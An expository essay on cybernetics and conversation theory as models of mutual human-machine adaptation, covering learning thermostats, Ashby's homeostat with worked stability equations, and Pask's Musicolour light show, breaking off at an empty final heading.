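# Second-order cybernetics and conversation theory as models of mutual adaptation between humans and machines

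## Cybernetics, the observer and two-way adaptation

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations, and its central idea is feedback. Second-order cybernetics, a later branch, includes the observer and the observer's purposes in the system being described. Conversation theory developed alongside it and treats learning as a process in which participants build concepts together and check that they agree about them. These ideas are relevant when a person and a machine interact long enough for both to change.

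Cybernetics took shape at a series of conferences on "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", which the Macy Foundation convened in the 1940s and 1950s. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948 after the Greek word for steersman. As Scott recounts in *Second-order Cybernetics* (2004), engineers, anthropologists, neurologists and economists had been building similar models in different vocabularies, and cybernetics gave them a common one. Scott worked for Gordon Pask, one of the field's main figures, and writes as a participant as well as a historian.

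### From a thermostat to a learning thermostat

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature set on its dial, and switches the heating on if the room is too cold. As the room warms, the reading rises until the thermostat switches the heating off. This is a feedback loop because the thermostat's actions affect its later input. If a timer ran the heating instead, there would be no loop, because the room's temperature would not affect the heater.

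A thermostat's goal is the temperature set on its dial. In cybernetics, a goal is a condition that a machine tends towards and restores after a disturbance, such as an open window. The term does not imply that the machine wants anything. A simple thermostat cannot change its own goal, so somebody has to turn the dial.

Coupling means joining two systems so that each one's output affects the other. A thermostat and its room are coupled, and so are the thermostat and a person who turns it up on cold evenings. Two systems can be coupled without either changing how it works, but adaptation requires such a change. Suppose a system responds to an input *x* with a response *r* = *f*(*x*). When the room cools and the heating comes on, *x* has changed and so has *r*, but *f* is the same. If the thermostat starts to let the room fall to 18 degrees at night because someone turned it down ten nights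 running, *f* has changed, since the same input now produces a different response.

Mutual adaptation is lasting change on both sides of a coupling, each in response to the other. When someone learns the buttons and quirks of an ordinary programmable thermostat, only the person adapts, because the device does not change. Two sides can also respond to each other without adapting. Someone who feels cold turns the dial up, the room overshoots, and the person turns it down again, but if both person and thermostat would respond the same way next winter, neither has adapted. To establish mutual adaptation, an investigator has to show that the person and the machine both respond differently to a familiar situation, that each change was caused by the partner rather than something else, such as the weather, and that the changes outlast the exchange that produced them.

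Something close to two-way adaptation occurs in households with learning thermostats. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought the Nest, a machine-learning thermostat that went on sale in 2011. Ten of the 23 also kept diaries for three weeks. The Nest took about a week to draw up a schedule from the temperatures people chose, and then kept revising it. One owner adjusted the dial constantly at first, because it was fun, and found that all his changes had shaped the schedule. This led him to change his own behaviour: he erased the schedule and started again, making no more than three changes a day.

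This did not last. After nine months of use, the same owner reported that the device had stopped updating when he deleted some temporary settings, that he had entered the whole current schedule by hand, and that the fault was probably his. Another owner found his home office at about 80 degrees Fahrenheit because the device had wrongly registered the house as empty. He switched off the feature responsible but still walked past the sensor once an hour for six hours. Only the owner changed his habits in this case, and the change probably achieved nothing. These accounts are self-reports from early buyers, who were mostly male, well off and good with technology. They are evidence that such patterns occur, but they can't reliably indicate how often.

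Yang and Newman use "co-adaptation" for what the owners they studied did. Other researchers use such terms loosely. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025) reviewed studies of people working with robots and other artificial agents. They found that researchers used "co-" to mean both "collaborative" and "mutual", and sometimes used "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. About 84 per cent of the papers they assessed described two-way adaptation and about 6 per cent only one-way, although they had searched specifically for two-way adaptation. Their criteria set no minimum duration, so the 84 per cent may well include a good deal of turn-taking.

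*Becoming Team Members* (2021), a study of human-robot teamwork by van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, splits co-learning into two alternating stages. Partners adapt to the task and to each other, then sustain what worked, including adjustments they made by chance, by communicating about it. In her dissertation, *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, van Zoelen adds that stable strategies emerge and are interrupted by sudden shifts, so co-adaptation is not gradual. If this holds generally, a period of stable behavior is weak evidence that two partners have finished adapting.

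### Observed systems and observing systems

Three people matter most in the early history. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), a British psychiatrist, built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own internal settings by trial and error until certain quantities stayed within limits. He called this property ultrastability. Gordon Pask (1928–1996), a British cybernetician, built machines that trained people or performed with them. He later developed conversation theory, which includes teachback, a test in which the learner explains the topic back to the teacher. Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002), an Austrian-born physicist, edited the Macy proceedings and ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois from 1958 to 1976, where Ashby and Pask were visiting scholars.

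In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1979) drew the standard distinction between first-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observed systems, and second-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observing systems. He credits Pask with a parallel version, in which the observer specifies the system's purpose in first-order analysis and his own purpose in second-order analysis. Von Foerster wanted to include the observer for ethical reasons as much as scientific ones.

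A first-order description of a heating system covers the thermostat, the heater and the room, and reports that the loop holds 20 degrees. A second-order description also includes the observer and the purpose that led them to call 20 degrees the goal and to count holding it as success. Yang and Newman, for example, declined to call the Nest thermostat a success or a failure because the verdict depended on the observer's purpose. It was doing reasonably well as a commercial product, but it was much less clearly a success as a way to save energy or to give people learning features they could actually use.

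The numbering can mislead, though, because second-order cybernetics was a change of emphasis among people who knew each other. *Second-Order Cybernetics*, an entry on the reference site Principia Cybernetica, points out that Ashby and most of the other founders already accepted, openly or by implication, that models depend on whoever makes them. Von Foerster and Pask had also helped to develop first-order cybernetics in the 1950s and 1960s.

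### Alignment and goal conflict

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers define it in many ways, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that not all of these definitions are compatible. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what "intend" means. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets, a list that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) discusses.

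A thermostat can show how a user's instruction, intention and interest differ. One Nest owner turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat. His instruction was to lower the temperature, but he intended this only for her stay. The device treated the setting as a standing preference and kept applying it. His interest, meaning what was objectively best for him, might have been different again, perhaps a smaller electricity bill.

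*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual view of alignment, in which the machine is fitted to people's fixed aims, leaves out long-term interaction, during which people's aims change as well. Bidirectional alignment is the view that alignment includes both fitting AI to people and helping people understand, criticise and adapt to AI. It overlaps with mutual adaptation but is not the same. For example, a course that teaches nurses to catch a fixed model's mistakes serves the human half of bidirectional alignment, but it isn't mutual adaptation because the model never changes.

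Change in people is not good in itself. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey that treats alignment as a process of human-machine interaction, lists as a risk that people will drift from their ideal values through interacting with autonomous agents. Anyone who recommends mutual adaptation therefore needs to explain which changes in people are welcome and who decides.

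A goal conflict exists when no single outcome satisfies both sides' goals. Take a room with a heater and an air conditioner. If the heater keeps the room above 18 degrees and the air conditioner keeps it below 24, they leave each other alone. Swap the two numbers and they fight without end. Better information would not stop them, since each could have a perfect reading of the other's setting and the fight would go on. The daughter's visit was a different sort of trouble. The owner and the device clashed only because the device had no way to register that the change was temporary, and a button marked "just for this week" might have settled it. (Yang and Newman propose something of the kind, which they call exception flagging, and concede that people may not always know at the time that an action is an exception.)

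Labels such as "adaptive" and "interactive" cover all these arrangements. Four questions separate them:

1. Who changes, and does the change last?
2. Who sets the goal?
3. What counts as success?
4. What happens when goals clash?

In some homes, the Nest thermostat and its owner both changed, at least for a while. Nine participants, many of whom had regular schedules or steady temperatures, thought the device remembered their settings well enough. Eight thought the learning worked badly.

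The manufacturer and the members of the household all helped set the thermostat's goal. Whoever turned the dial supplied the data, but the manufacturer had decided that turns of the dial would count as data and that about two hours without movement would count as an empty house. One owner wrote the schedule himself to stop the device learning from his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low. Because several people used the thermostat in that house, adapting to "the user" could mean adapting to any of them.

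Success also had two meanings, saving energy and staying comfortable. Most buyers expected to save energy, but five said outright that they preferred comfort. Because people mostly turn a dial for comfort, a device that learned accurately from those adjustments could waste energy. The most concrete saving came from one owner's own decision. He noticed that his air conditioner was running ten hours a day or more, raised the setting by one degree, and saw the running time fall to six or seven hours. Even this before-and-after comparison doesn't account for the weather.

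When the owner and the thermostat conflicted, the owner formally had the final say. Anyone could edit the schedule or turn off the learning, and one household stopped using the device altogether. But many owners could not tell how the device would use a correction, so they had less control in practice. One called the thermostat "arrogant" because it moved away from a temperature chosen for that evening.

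### Anticipation and influence

When an old machine resembles a new research programme, the evidence usually supports a claim of anticipation rather than influence. An earlier idea anticipates a later one if it came first and resembles it in a specific way. It influences the later one if somebody brought it into the later work. Dates and a careful comparison are enough to establish anticipation, but influence requires evidence of a connection, such as a shared workplace, an acknowledgement, or a borrowed method with its source cited.

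*Making Effective Decisions* (2025) traces one such connection through the Ecogame, an interactive computer artwork of 1970, and George Mallen, who worked on it after a period at Pask's company in the mid-1960s. The paper credits conversation theory with directly influencing Mallen, but Pask published the theory only from 1973 onwards. Mallen must instead have been influenced by the experiments and working ideas behind it. Pask wrote that the theory had emerged from more than a decade of such work.

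Second-order cybernetics and conversation theory have also directly influenced some recent AI research. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) cites Pask's theory by name and uses his technical terms to describe how people and AI agents might work together. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, explicitly draws on second-order cybernetics for its framework. It also compares reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, to first-order regulation. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the technique's inventors drew on cybernetics.

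In 1960 Wiener warned that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Shen and colleagues trace alignment back to that sentence, and so does *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. These citations show that alignment researchers know the passage and regard it as an ancestor, but not that it shaped anyone's methods, since a field can identify a predecessor after its work is well under way. The warning also covers only one direction, from human purpose to machine. Even if Wiener did influence present-day alignment, that would not show that Pask and von Foerster did too.

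## Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a nervous system that obeys ordinary physical laws could change its behaviour, and why the change should usually be an improvement. His example was a kitten that at first may walk almost into a fire, spit at it or dab at it with a paw, but later sits at a comfortable distance. He proposed a mechanism that changes its own settings at random when things go badly and leaves them alone when things go well, and he built the homeostat to test the idea. Because its units can adapt to one another, the homeostat is also about the simplest case of mutual adaptation.

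### Four magnets and their switches

Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* dates the homeostat's completion to March 1948. The machine has four identical units. Each has a pivoted magnet and a needle that shows how far the magnet has turned from its central position. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage on the wire depends on the magnet's angle. A valve turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation from its central position. The current flows through coils in the other three units and pushes their magnets, so all four units affect one another.

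Each connection has two settings. One determines whether a swing to the right in one unit pushes another unit's needle right or left, and the other determines how strong the push is. An operator can choose both by hand or leave them to a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions. Ashby took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers, so the next position was no more likely to work than the last. Four uniselectors give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

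When a unit's needle swings about 45 degrees from the centre, the current becomes strong enough to close a relay, which moves that unit's uniselector to its next position. The uniselector steps again every two or three seconds until the needle returns to within that angle.

Suppose the units' settings already keep the system stable, and an operator pushes one needle aside. The currents change and move the other needles, which changes the currents again until all four needles return to the centre. The units have responded without adapting, because their settings have stayed the same.

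If the operator reverses one of the connections, a small deviation may produce a push that enlarges it, driving the needle outwards until it passes 45 degrees and the uniselector steps. If the new values also drive the needle outwards, the uniselector steps again, and this continues until a setting happens to bring the needle back and the relay opens. One of Ashby's recordings shows a single unit, connected to itself, going through this twice. After one reversal, the first new setting worked; after the other, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

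Ultrastability combines two feedback loops. In the homeostat, a fast loop runs through the magnets and corrects small disturbances, while a slower one changes the fast loop's settings whenever the fast loop fails. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. An ordinary automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round will increase a small roll until the plane crashes. An ultrastable one would also increase the roll at first, but the growing roll would trigger new settings until one of them levelled the plane.

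Ashby called the quantities that an animal must keep within limits, such as body temperature and blood sugar, essential variables. Di Paolo (2006), in a set of lecture slides titled *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, raises a difficulty with the term. If a variable is essential, how can it leave its limits without killing the animal, and if the animal survives, in what sense was the variable essential? Ashby partly answered this by distinguishing two sets of limits. The limits that trigger a change of settings must lie inside the ones that kill, so that the search for new settings starts while there is still time. This explains how an animal can survive a search, but not how an investigator should decide which variables are essential. Nothing in the homeostat dies at 45 degrees, so when Ashby chose that limit he also chose what would count as failure.

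### A model with two units

The friction on the magnets is heavy enough for Ashby to treat each needle's speed as a weighted sum of all the deviations. With only two units, and with each needle drawn back towards its own centre at a rate equal to its deviation, the equations are:

*x*₁′ = −*x*₁ + *a*·*x*₂

*x*₂′ = *b*·*x*₁ − *x*₂

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the deviations of the two needles, and the primes mark their rates of change. The number *a* gives the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and *b* the effect of unit 1 on unit 2.

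Substituting solutions that grow or shrink as *e*^(λ*t*) gives (λ + 1)² = *ab*, so λ = −1 ± √(*ab*). Deviations die away, and the pair is stable, when both values of λ have a negative real part. If *ab* is negative, the square root is imaginary and the needles oscillate, but the real part stays at −1, so the oscillation shrinks. If *ab* lies between 0 and 1, both values are negative. At *ab* = 1 one value is zero, so a deviation can persist, and above 1 one value is positive, so deviations grow. The pair is therefore stable exactly when *ab* is below 1. One of Ashby's examples has this form, with *b* = 1 and a constant added. Its resting state is stable at *a* = 0, disappears at *a* = 1 and is unstable at *a* = 2.

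Suppose an operator has fixed *b* at 2, and unit 1's uniselector controls *a*, which also starts at 2. Then *ab* = 4, and λ is 1 or −3. If both needles are one degree to the right of centre, each has a pull of 1 towards the centre and a push of 2 away from it. Both deviations grow as *e*^*t* and reach 45 degrees after about 3.8 units of time.

The uniselector steps, and the new value of *a* happens to be −1. This makes *ab* = −2 and λ = −1 ± 1.41*i*, so the needles swing in shrinking arcs until they come to rest. Needle 2 carries on to about 50 degrees before it turns back. If unit 2 had its own switch that reacted instantly, it would discard a stable arrangement at this point. This is why the homeostat needed a pause of two or three seconds between trials.

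The fault lay in the combination of *a* at 2 and *b* at 2. With *b* at 0.4, an *a* of 2 would have been fine, and with *b* at 2, any *a* below 0.5 would have worked. Each unit returns to the centre on its own, so inspecting the units one at a time would not have found the fault.

### The reversed connection

In chapter 9 of *Design for a Brain*, Ashby reports an experiment with three units connected in a ring. Unit 1 acted on unit 2, unit 2 on unit 3, and unit 3 on unit 1. He fixed the last connection so that unit 1 moved in the opposite direction to unit 3. A uniselector controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and Ashby controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 3 by hand.

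At first, when Ashby pushed needle 1 down, needle 2 followed it down and needle 3 followed needle 2. Unit 3 then forced needle 1 back up, which kept the ring stable. Next he reversed the connection from unit 2 to unit 3. A downward push on needle 1 now came back round the ring as another downward push, and the ring became unstable. The uniselector stepped through new settings until stability returned. When Ashby tested the ring again, needle 2 moved in the opposite direction to needle 1, because the machine had reversed the connection it controlled and so cancelled out his reversal.

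Ashby compared this with a rat that has learned to turn right for food and then finds the food on the left. Di Paolo describes a later robot that does something similar. Its designers had evolved it to approach lights and to keep the activity of its artificial neurons within limits. When they swapped its left and right sensors, it became unstable, its connections changed, and eventually it approached lights again.

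This kind of adaptation can leave a machine dependent on its partner. In another test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable until the uniselectors moved to new settings. When he gently removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new settings depended on the constraint.

### The trainer in the loop

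Ashby also trained the homeostat, using three connected units. When he forced needle 1 to move, needle 2 had to move the opposite way. If it did not, he punished the machine by pushing needle 3 to an extreme position. On the first test, needle 2 moved the same way as needle 1, so he pushed needle 3 over, and the uniselectors changed the settings. The same thing happened on the second test. On the third, needle 2 moved as required, so he left needle 3 alone. Needle 2 also moved correctly on the fourth and fifth tests.

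Ashby was a component in this experiment, because part of the machine's feedback ran from the movement of needle 2 through his hand to needle 3. He distinguished two roles that an experimenter plays, planning the rules and then obeying them, and said that only the second put the experimenter inside the system. An obedient assistant or an apparatus could have followed the rules equally well. In another of his examples, a sheet of glass fills this second role. A pike in an aquarium struck the glass whenever it dashed at the minnows on the other side, and these collisions were enough to train it.

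Ashby concluded that an animal in training behaves like an ultrastable system adapting to another system "of fixed characteristics". He and the machine were coupled, but only the machine adapted, while his rule stayed the same from the first test to the fifth. He had chosen that rule as the experiment's planner, a role he set aside, so his description includes his actions but not the purpose behind them.

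If the trainer adapts too, it is much harder to tell what the training achieved. If Ashby had lost patience after the second failure and decided to accept movement in the same direction, he would have stopped punishing the machine, and the uniselectors would have stopped moving, just as they do after successful training. The recording alone could not show whether the machine had met the standard or the trainer had dropped it. An investigator would need a separate record of what the trainer wanted at the start.

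A changing trainer can also undo what the machine has learned. The homeostat keeps no copy of its old settings, so if it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it has to search again. Ashby partly solved this by reversing one connection back and forth from time to time. The uniselector stepped until it reached a setting that was stable in both positions, and after that the reversals made no difference. But he was still following a fixed pattern that the machine's behavior did not affect.

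Later in the book, Ashby considers two ultrastable subsystems that act on each other, and argues that each adapts to the other as an animal adapts to its environment. Together they form a larger ultrastable system that keeps changing until both sets of variables stay within their limits. In Pask's later machines, a person was one member of such a pair. However, neither member gives the other a fixed standard to adapt to, and Ashby's argument that they will settle assumes that some arrangement satisfies both.

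### Each part's veto

An equilibrium is a state that does not change over time. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, showed that a whole made of two coupled parts is at equilibrium if and only if each part is at equilibrium under the conditions the other provides. If the whole is not changing, then neither part is changing, so each is at equilibrium under the constant input it receives from the other. Conversely, if each part would stay the same given its present input, the whole stays the same.

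Ashby described this metaphorically as each part having a power of veto, which it exercises simply by continuing to change. If one part reaches a state in which it would stay while the other is still changing, the other's changing output will probably set the first moving again.

He used the principle to explain the homeostat itself. Treat the needles as one part, and the relay and uniselectors as the other. The needles can come to rest at the centre or jam at their extremes. When they jam, the relay is on and the uniselectors keep stepping, so the whole is not at equilibrium. Only the central positions escape the veto. (Ashby gives the switching part 781,250 states, twice the earlier figure, because he now counts whether the relay is on or off.)

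An equilibrium may not last even without a veto. In the two-unit model with *a* = *b* = 2, two needles exactly at the centre would stay there, but the slightest touch would send them away. A lasting equilibrium can also be undesirable. Ashby's example is petrol, which tends to stay alight once lit.

Battle ran into this problem with a modern version of the machine, a two-unit homeostat that steers a small wheeled robot. Whenever the light reaching the robot fell below a minimum, the program chose new random settings, and Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted a minute. Many of the stable settings made the robot spin on the spot, which kept the light level constant. Battle was more interested in another setting, which drove the robot backwards around the lamp once every 6.7 seconds. Both behaviours counted as stable because the test measured only whether the variables stayed within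 their limits.

### When the limits are incompatible

A unit's goal depends on its limits and on how it is connected to the variable it regulates. Ashby gives the example of a unit whose internal limits are 0 and 10, connected to an outside variable *v*. If the connection transmits 5*v* − 20, the unit stays within its limits only while *v* is between 4 and 6. If it transmits 5*v* + 5, *v* has to be between −1 and 1. Whoever controls the constant therefore controls the unit's goal.

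If two such units are connected to the same *v*, one through each kind of connection, at least one is always outside its limits, because no number lies both between 4 and 6 and between −1 and 1. That unit's uniselector keeps stepping. One unit may come to rest for a while, but the other goes on changing and eventually moves *v* outside the resting unit's limits. The search never ends, and more settings would not help. Ashby quotes the biologist Jennings, who had observed that a single-celled pond animal keeps changing its behaviour until it finds relief, "provided such a condition exists", which it does not for these two units.

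The uniselectors can change how a unit responds, but not its limits. Someone outside the machine has to move a limit, alter a connection, disconnect a unit or give each unit its own variable. All but the last change what at least one unit regulates or whether it regulates at all, so that person has to decide which side gives way.

Well into the third and last part of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby remarks that he has not yet explicitly considered competition between regulators. He sketches a game in which each player keeps its strategy while the payments are satisfactory and changes it when they fall too low, and he refers readers to von Neumann's theory of games. The sketch doesn't cover games in which no outcome satisfies every player.

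### How long the search takes

Even when a solution exists, a random search may take too long to find it. Ashby raised this objection himself, writing that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". Suppose each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, independently of the others, and that finding a setting for one environment takes a second on average. Finding a setting that suits three environments will then take about a minute and a half on average, and finding one that suits twenty will take more than 300 billion years.

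Adding variables has the same effect. Suppose a system has 1,000 variables, and each has an even chance of becoming stable in any second. If all of them must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If each can become stable in turn and then stay stable while the rest continue, the average wait is 1,000 divided by one half, which is 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. (Ashby printed 8 minutes, apparently because he multiplied by a half instead of dividing.)

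Ashby replied that the variables in a brain and its surroundings are not all connected to one another. Many are constant most of the time, and while constant they separate one group of active variables from another. A learner driver on an empty road can practise steering without thinking about the gears, and can practise changing gear on a bench without steering. The two skills interact only occasionally, such as on a corner. Ashby called a system of such partly independent ultrastable subsystems multistable. It can adapt piece by piece, and usually does, because small groups of variables become stable far sooner than large ones.

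He demonstrated a small case on the homeostat. Bars across two of the troughs restricted the needles, so that unit 1 interacted with unit 2 when its needle was above the centre and with unit 3 when it was below. The original settings were unstable. The first change made unit 1 stable with unit 2 but not with unit 3, and the second did the opposite. The third also failed, but the fourth made it stable with both.

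In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby calculated that a searcher could find one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe in just over four minutes by asking each second which half of the remaining atoms contained it. Checking the atoms one by one would be hopeless. The homeostat cannot search by halving, because halving requires information about whole groups of possibilities and the homeostat's relay responds only to the setting in use. Ashby suggested finding the right value for one subsystem at a time, which works when the subsystems are separate enough.

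This answers the objection for problems that can be split into parts and solved one part at a time, and Ashby thought that most problems on earth are like this. He had no general proof, and he admitted that the mathematics needed to show whether ultrastability could coordinate something like ten billion neurons had hardly begun. How far the reply extends to a person and a machine depends on what they are adapting to. A learning thermostat can learn the right settings for weekday mornings, then learn those for weekend evenings without losing the first. It can't learn to manage comfort and the heating bill separately, because every turn of the dial changes both.

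## Pask's Musicolour

With Musicolour, a light show driven by live music, Gordon Pask tried to get the musician and the machine to adapt to each other. When Ashby trained the homeostat, only the machine adapted, because Ashby followed a fixed rule. Pask built Musicolour with the physicist Robin McKinnon-Wood and toured it round English theatres, clubs and dance halls until 1957. A musician played, the machine turned the sound into moving coloured light, and the musician watched the lights and changed what she played. If she played the same sort of thing for too long, the lights stopped responding, which Pask called boredom.

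Most of the evidence about Musicolour comes from *A Comment, a Case History and a Plan*, an essay that Pask wrote in 1967 and published in 1971. It dates the first machine to 1953. In *The control of control*, Rosen (2008) compared the essay with Pask's papers in Vienna and found that Pask's memory was not always reliable. For example, Pask placed a show at the Boltons Theatre in London in 1955, but the surviving programme gives the date as 12 January 1954.

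Pask and McKinnon-Wood had earlier tried to build a device that would write down a tune as somebody played it on the piano. It failed partly because the pianist could not keep exactly to the metronome, so they began building a metronome that followed the pianist. Musicolour also adapted to the player. Pask complained that Walt Disney's *Fantasia* had spread the idea of a fixed relation between sounds and sights. He thought the relation was personal and people learned it during a performance, so he wanted a machine that each performer could train. Theatre lighting still commonly relies on static sets of stored parameters, according to *Real-time lighting design*, which takes Musicolour as its starting point for a more co-operative kind of control.

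### From microphone to lamp

A microphone picked up the instrument, and an amplifier passed the signal to a bank of up to eight filters. Early versions had only band-pass filters, each letting through a range of pitches. Later versions added filters for attack (how sharply a note begins) and rhythm. Each filter had eight possible settings, which determined the frequency range on a band-pass filter and a delay on the others. Eight filters with eight settings each give 8⁸, or 16,777,216, combinations, about 43 times as many as the homeostat's uniselectors allowed.

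The machine averaged each filter's output over a short period, rectified it and compared the result with a threshold. If the level exceeded the threshold, the unit fired and a dimmer brought up a lamp. The filter's setting also controlled a motorised wheel of patterns or colours, so changing the setting altered both the sounds the lamp responded to and what it projected.

The thresholds also moved, each following the average level of its input, according to Bird and Di Paolo in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter's output jumps from 0 to a steady 10 while the threshold is at 4. The lamp comes on and the threshold starts to climb. When the threshold reaches 10, the input no longer exceeds it, so the lamp goes out even though the note is still sounding. In silence, the threshold fell until almost any noise in the room could set off the lights,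 though a gain control limited the disruption to the show.

In Pask's printed text, the threshold falls while the unit fires, which looks like a mistake. In the same example, the threshold would drop further below 10 the longer the note lasted, so the lamp would stay on and the most monotonous player would get the most dependable response. But Pask wrote that the machine habituated, meaning that its response to a repeated stimulus died away. A threshold that follows the average produces habituation, so Bird and Di Paolo's description is probably closer to what the circuit did.

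### The selection rule

A separate rule changed the filters' settings. According to Pask, a filter kept each setting for at least about five seconds. The machine then switched it to the setting that scored highest on the time since it was last used plus a figure of merit. Bird and Di Paolo explain that a setting had more merit if it made the filter's unit fire at different times from the other units. This mattered because two units that always fired together would have given the performer only one thing to play with.

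In this example with invented numbers, one filter has three settings instead of eight. Setting A has a merit of 14, B has 6 and C has 2, and each second out of use adds one point. A has just completed its minimum five seconds, while B has been out of use for 5 seconds and C for 10. The example also assumes that the current setting can be chosen again, with a waiting time of zero.

| Time | A | B | C | Next setting |
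|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0 + 14 = 14 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 10 + 2 = 12 | A |
| 10 seconds | 0 + 14 = 14 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 15 + 2 = 17 | C |
| 15 seconds | 5 + 14 = 19 | 15 + 6 = 21 | 0 + 2 = 2 | B |
| 20 seconds | 10 + 14 = 24 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | A |

A wins the first comparison on merit. Five seconds later it loses with the same merit, because the others have been waiting longer. The machine then uses C, B and A again. At 25 seconds the sums are the same as they were at 5, so the filter repeats a 20-second cycle in which A gets ten seconds and the other two get five each. A setting with higher merit is used for longer, but never permanently, because the waiting times of the others grow while it is in use.

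The performer affects the merits. If she repeats herself, the thresholds rise to match the sound and the units stop firing, which leaves little difference between them. If this lowered A's merit to 8, C would replace it after five seconds instead of ten. If she varied her playing enough to raise A's merit to 20, A would last for fifteen seconds. So "boredom" was the combined effect of rising thresholds, falling merit and a clock.

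Pangaro (2016), who collaborated with Pask and did his doctorate under him, describes the effect from the pianist's point of view in *Questions for Conversation Theory or Conversation Theory in One Hour*. At first the lights flashed in direct response to notes in a certain range, and the pianist enjoyed making them flash. After she had played in that range for perhaps 10 or 15 seconds, the machine began to respond to higher or lower notes instead, and she had to change her playing to get the lights back.

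### Training the machine

Pask reported that performers could train Musicolour. A pianist who liked a certain pattern with her high notes could strengthen the pairing by accentuating those notes. Players who knew the selection rule could build up sequences and link whole groups of musical properties. In his 1954 notes, Pask also mentioned a pedal the performer could use to enforce the pairings she preferred. He wrote that as the training went on, a performer came to think of the machine as an extension of himself.

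Jone Parry, the pianist at the Boltons and the project's music director, found it almost impossible to explain the training in terms of loudness or rhythm, and found words such as "mood" and "brilliance" more useful. One reviewer objected that a mechanical response to frequency and amplitude was an interpretation of sound, not of music, though he accepted that the same note did not always produce the same colours. The circuits did measure only sound, but a pianist who changes the mood of a piece usually changes its pitch, attack and rhythm as well. Parry may therefore have been able to steer the lights by thinking about mood, even though the machine could not detect it.

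Whether this was mutual adaptation depends on which changes lasted. Rosen reports that the machine's filters changed with each performance and that no simple adjustment could return it to its original state. Pask and McKinnon-Wood had a good way to measure such changes, because they tested the machine with a record player, which gave it exactly the same performance every time, and could time how long the boredom took to set in. Playing the same record before and after a pianist's session would have shown how the session had changed the machine.

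It is harder to establish whether the performer adapted to the machine. Pask judged Musicolour partly by whether conflicts with it extended a musician's repertoire. Looking back, McKinnon-Wood answered "Perhaps" to his own question of whether they had built a "variety amplifier".

### Disturbances and lost time

Pask also studied how performers responded to hidden disturbances in the system. Performers tolerated them better as their rapport with the machine grew, over a period of up to about an hour. One performer became so absorbed that he lost track of time between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

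These were informal observations without controls, and Pask called his studies of how the lights affected the playing "rough and ready". The growing tolerance may mean that performer and machine had learned to correct disturbances together, much as a stable homeostat returns its needles to the centre. But the performer may just have come to expect odd behaviour from the machine, or may have been watching the lights less closely after an hour. A useful control would have been to have a musician play for an hour to a recording of the lights from someone else's session. If that musician became just as tolerant, the machine's adaptation could not have been the cause.

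Pask refused to build random events into Musicolour because he thought that a closely involved performer would take them for responses to the music and become frustrated when they made no sense. If he was right, a performer's feeling that the machine is responding to her is weak evidence that it is. Musicolour held someone's attention for seven hours on the lost night, but this doesn't show that adaptation was the reason, since people also lose track of time at an ordinary piano.

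Any account of growing rapport also describes only the players who stayed. According to Rosen, many test players gave up because they could not bear the uncertainty at the beginning. Outside observers could not have settled the question either, because it became harder to tell how much the musician and the machine had each adapted as the two became better matched.

### Failure in the dance halls

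Pask and McKinnon-Wood first tried a small prototype at parties and in small venues. The touring version needed two vans and five people to set it up. At the Boltons they combined it with a marionette play called *Moon Music*, in which Parry's playing controlled some of the puppets as well as the lights. One puppet came loose at the premiere, and parts of others fell into the audience. The show closed after a week of technical problems. The rent was already paid for the month, so the company used the remaining time to turn the show into a concert. The reviewer for *The Freethinker* thought Parry an excellent pianist but found little stimulating in the combination of music and colour.

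As the debts grew, Pask considered adapting the system for jukeboxes. A regular engagement at Churchill's Club in London saved the business from bankruptcy. The club was intimate, and people took part by dancing to the music and the lights. After a year Musicolour moved to the Locarno in Streatham, a ballroom for several thousand people, where it controlled 120 kilowatts of lighting. Dancers there had exit signs and much else to look at besides the lights. Pask concluded that in such places Musicolour became "another fancy lighting effect" and was hard or impossible to use properly.

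The Locarno had far more light, but much weaker coupling. Musicolour worked only if somebody noticed how the lights responded and then changed the sound. A pianist facing the display could do both within seconds. A dancer in a crowd of thousands had no instrument, and could probably influence the machine only through the band, if the band was watching. If it wasn't, the thresholds and filters would still have adapted to the music, but without anyone in the hall adapting in return. The large halls were also the commercially viable ones. Bird and Di Paolo record a last performance at a London ball in 1957, after which the partners shelved Musicolour and concentrated on teaching machines.

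### The machine's goal

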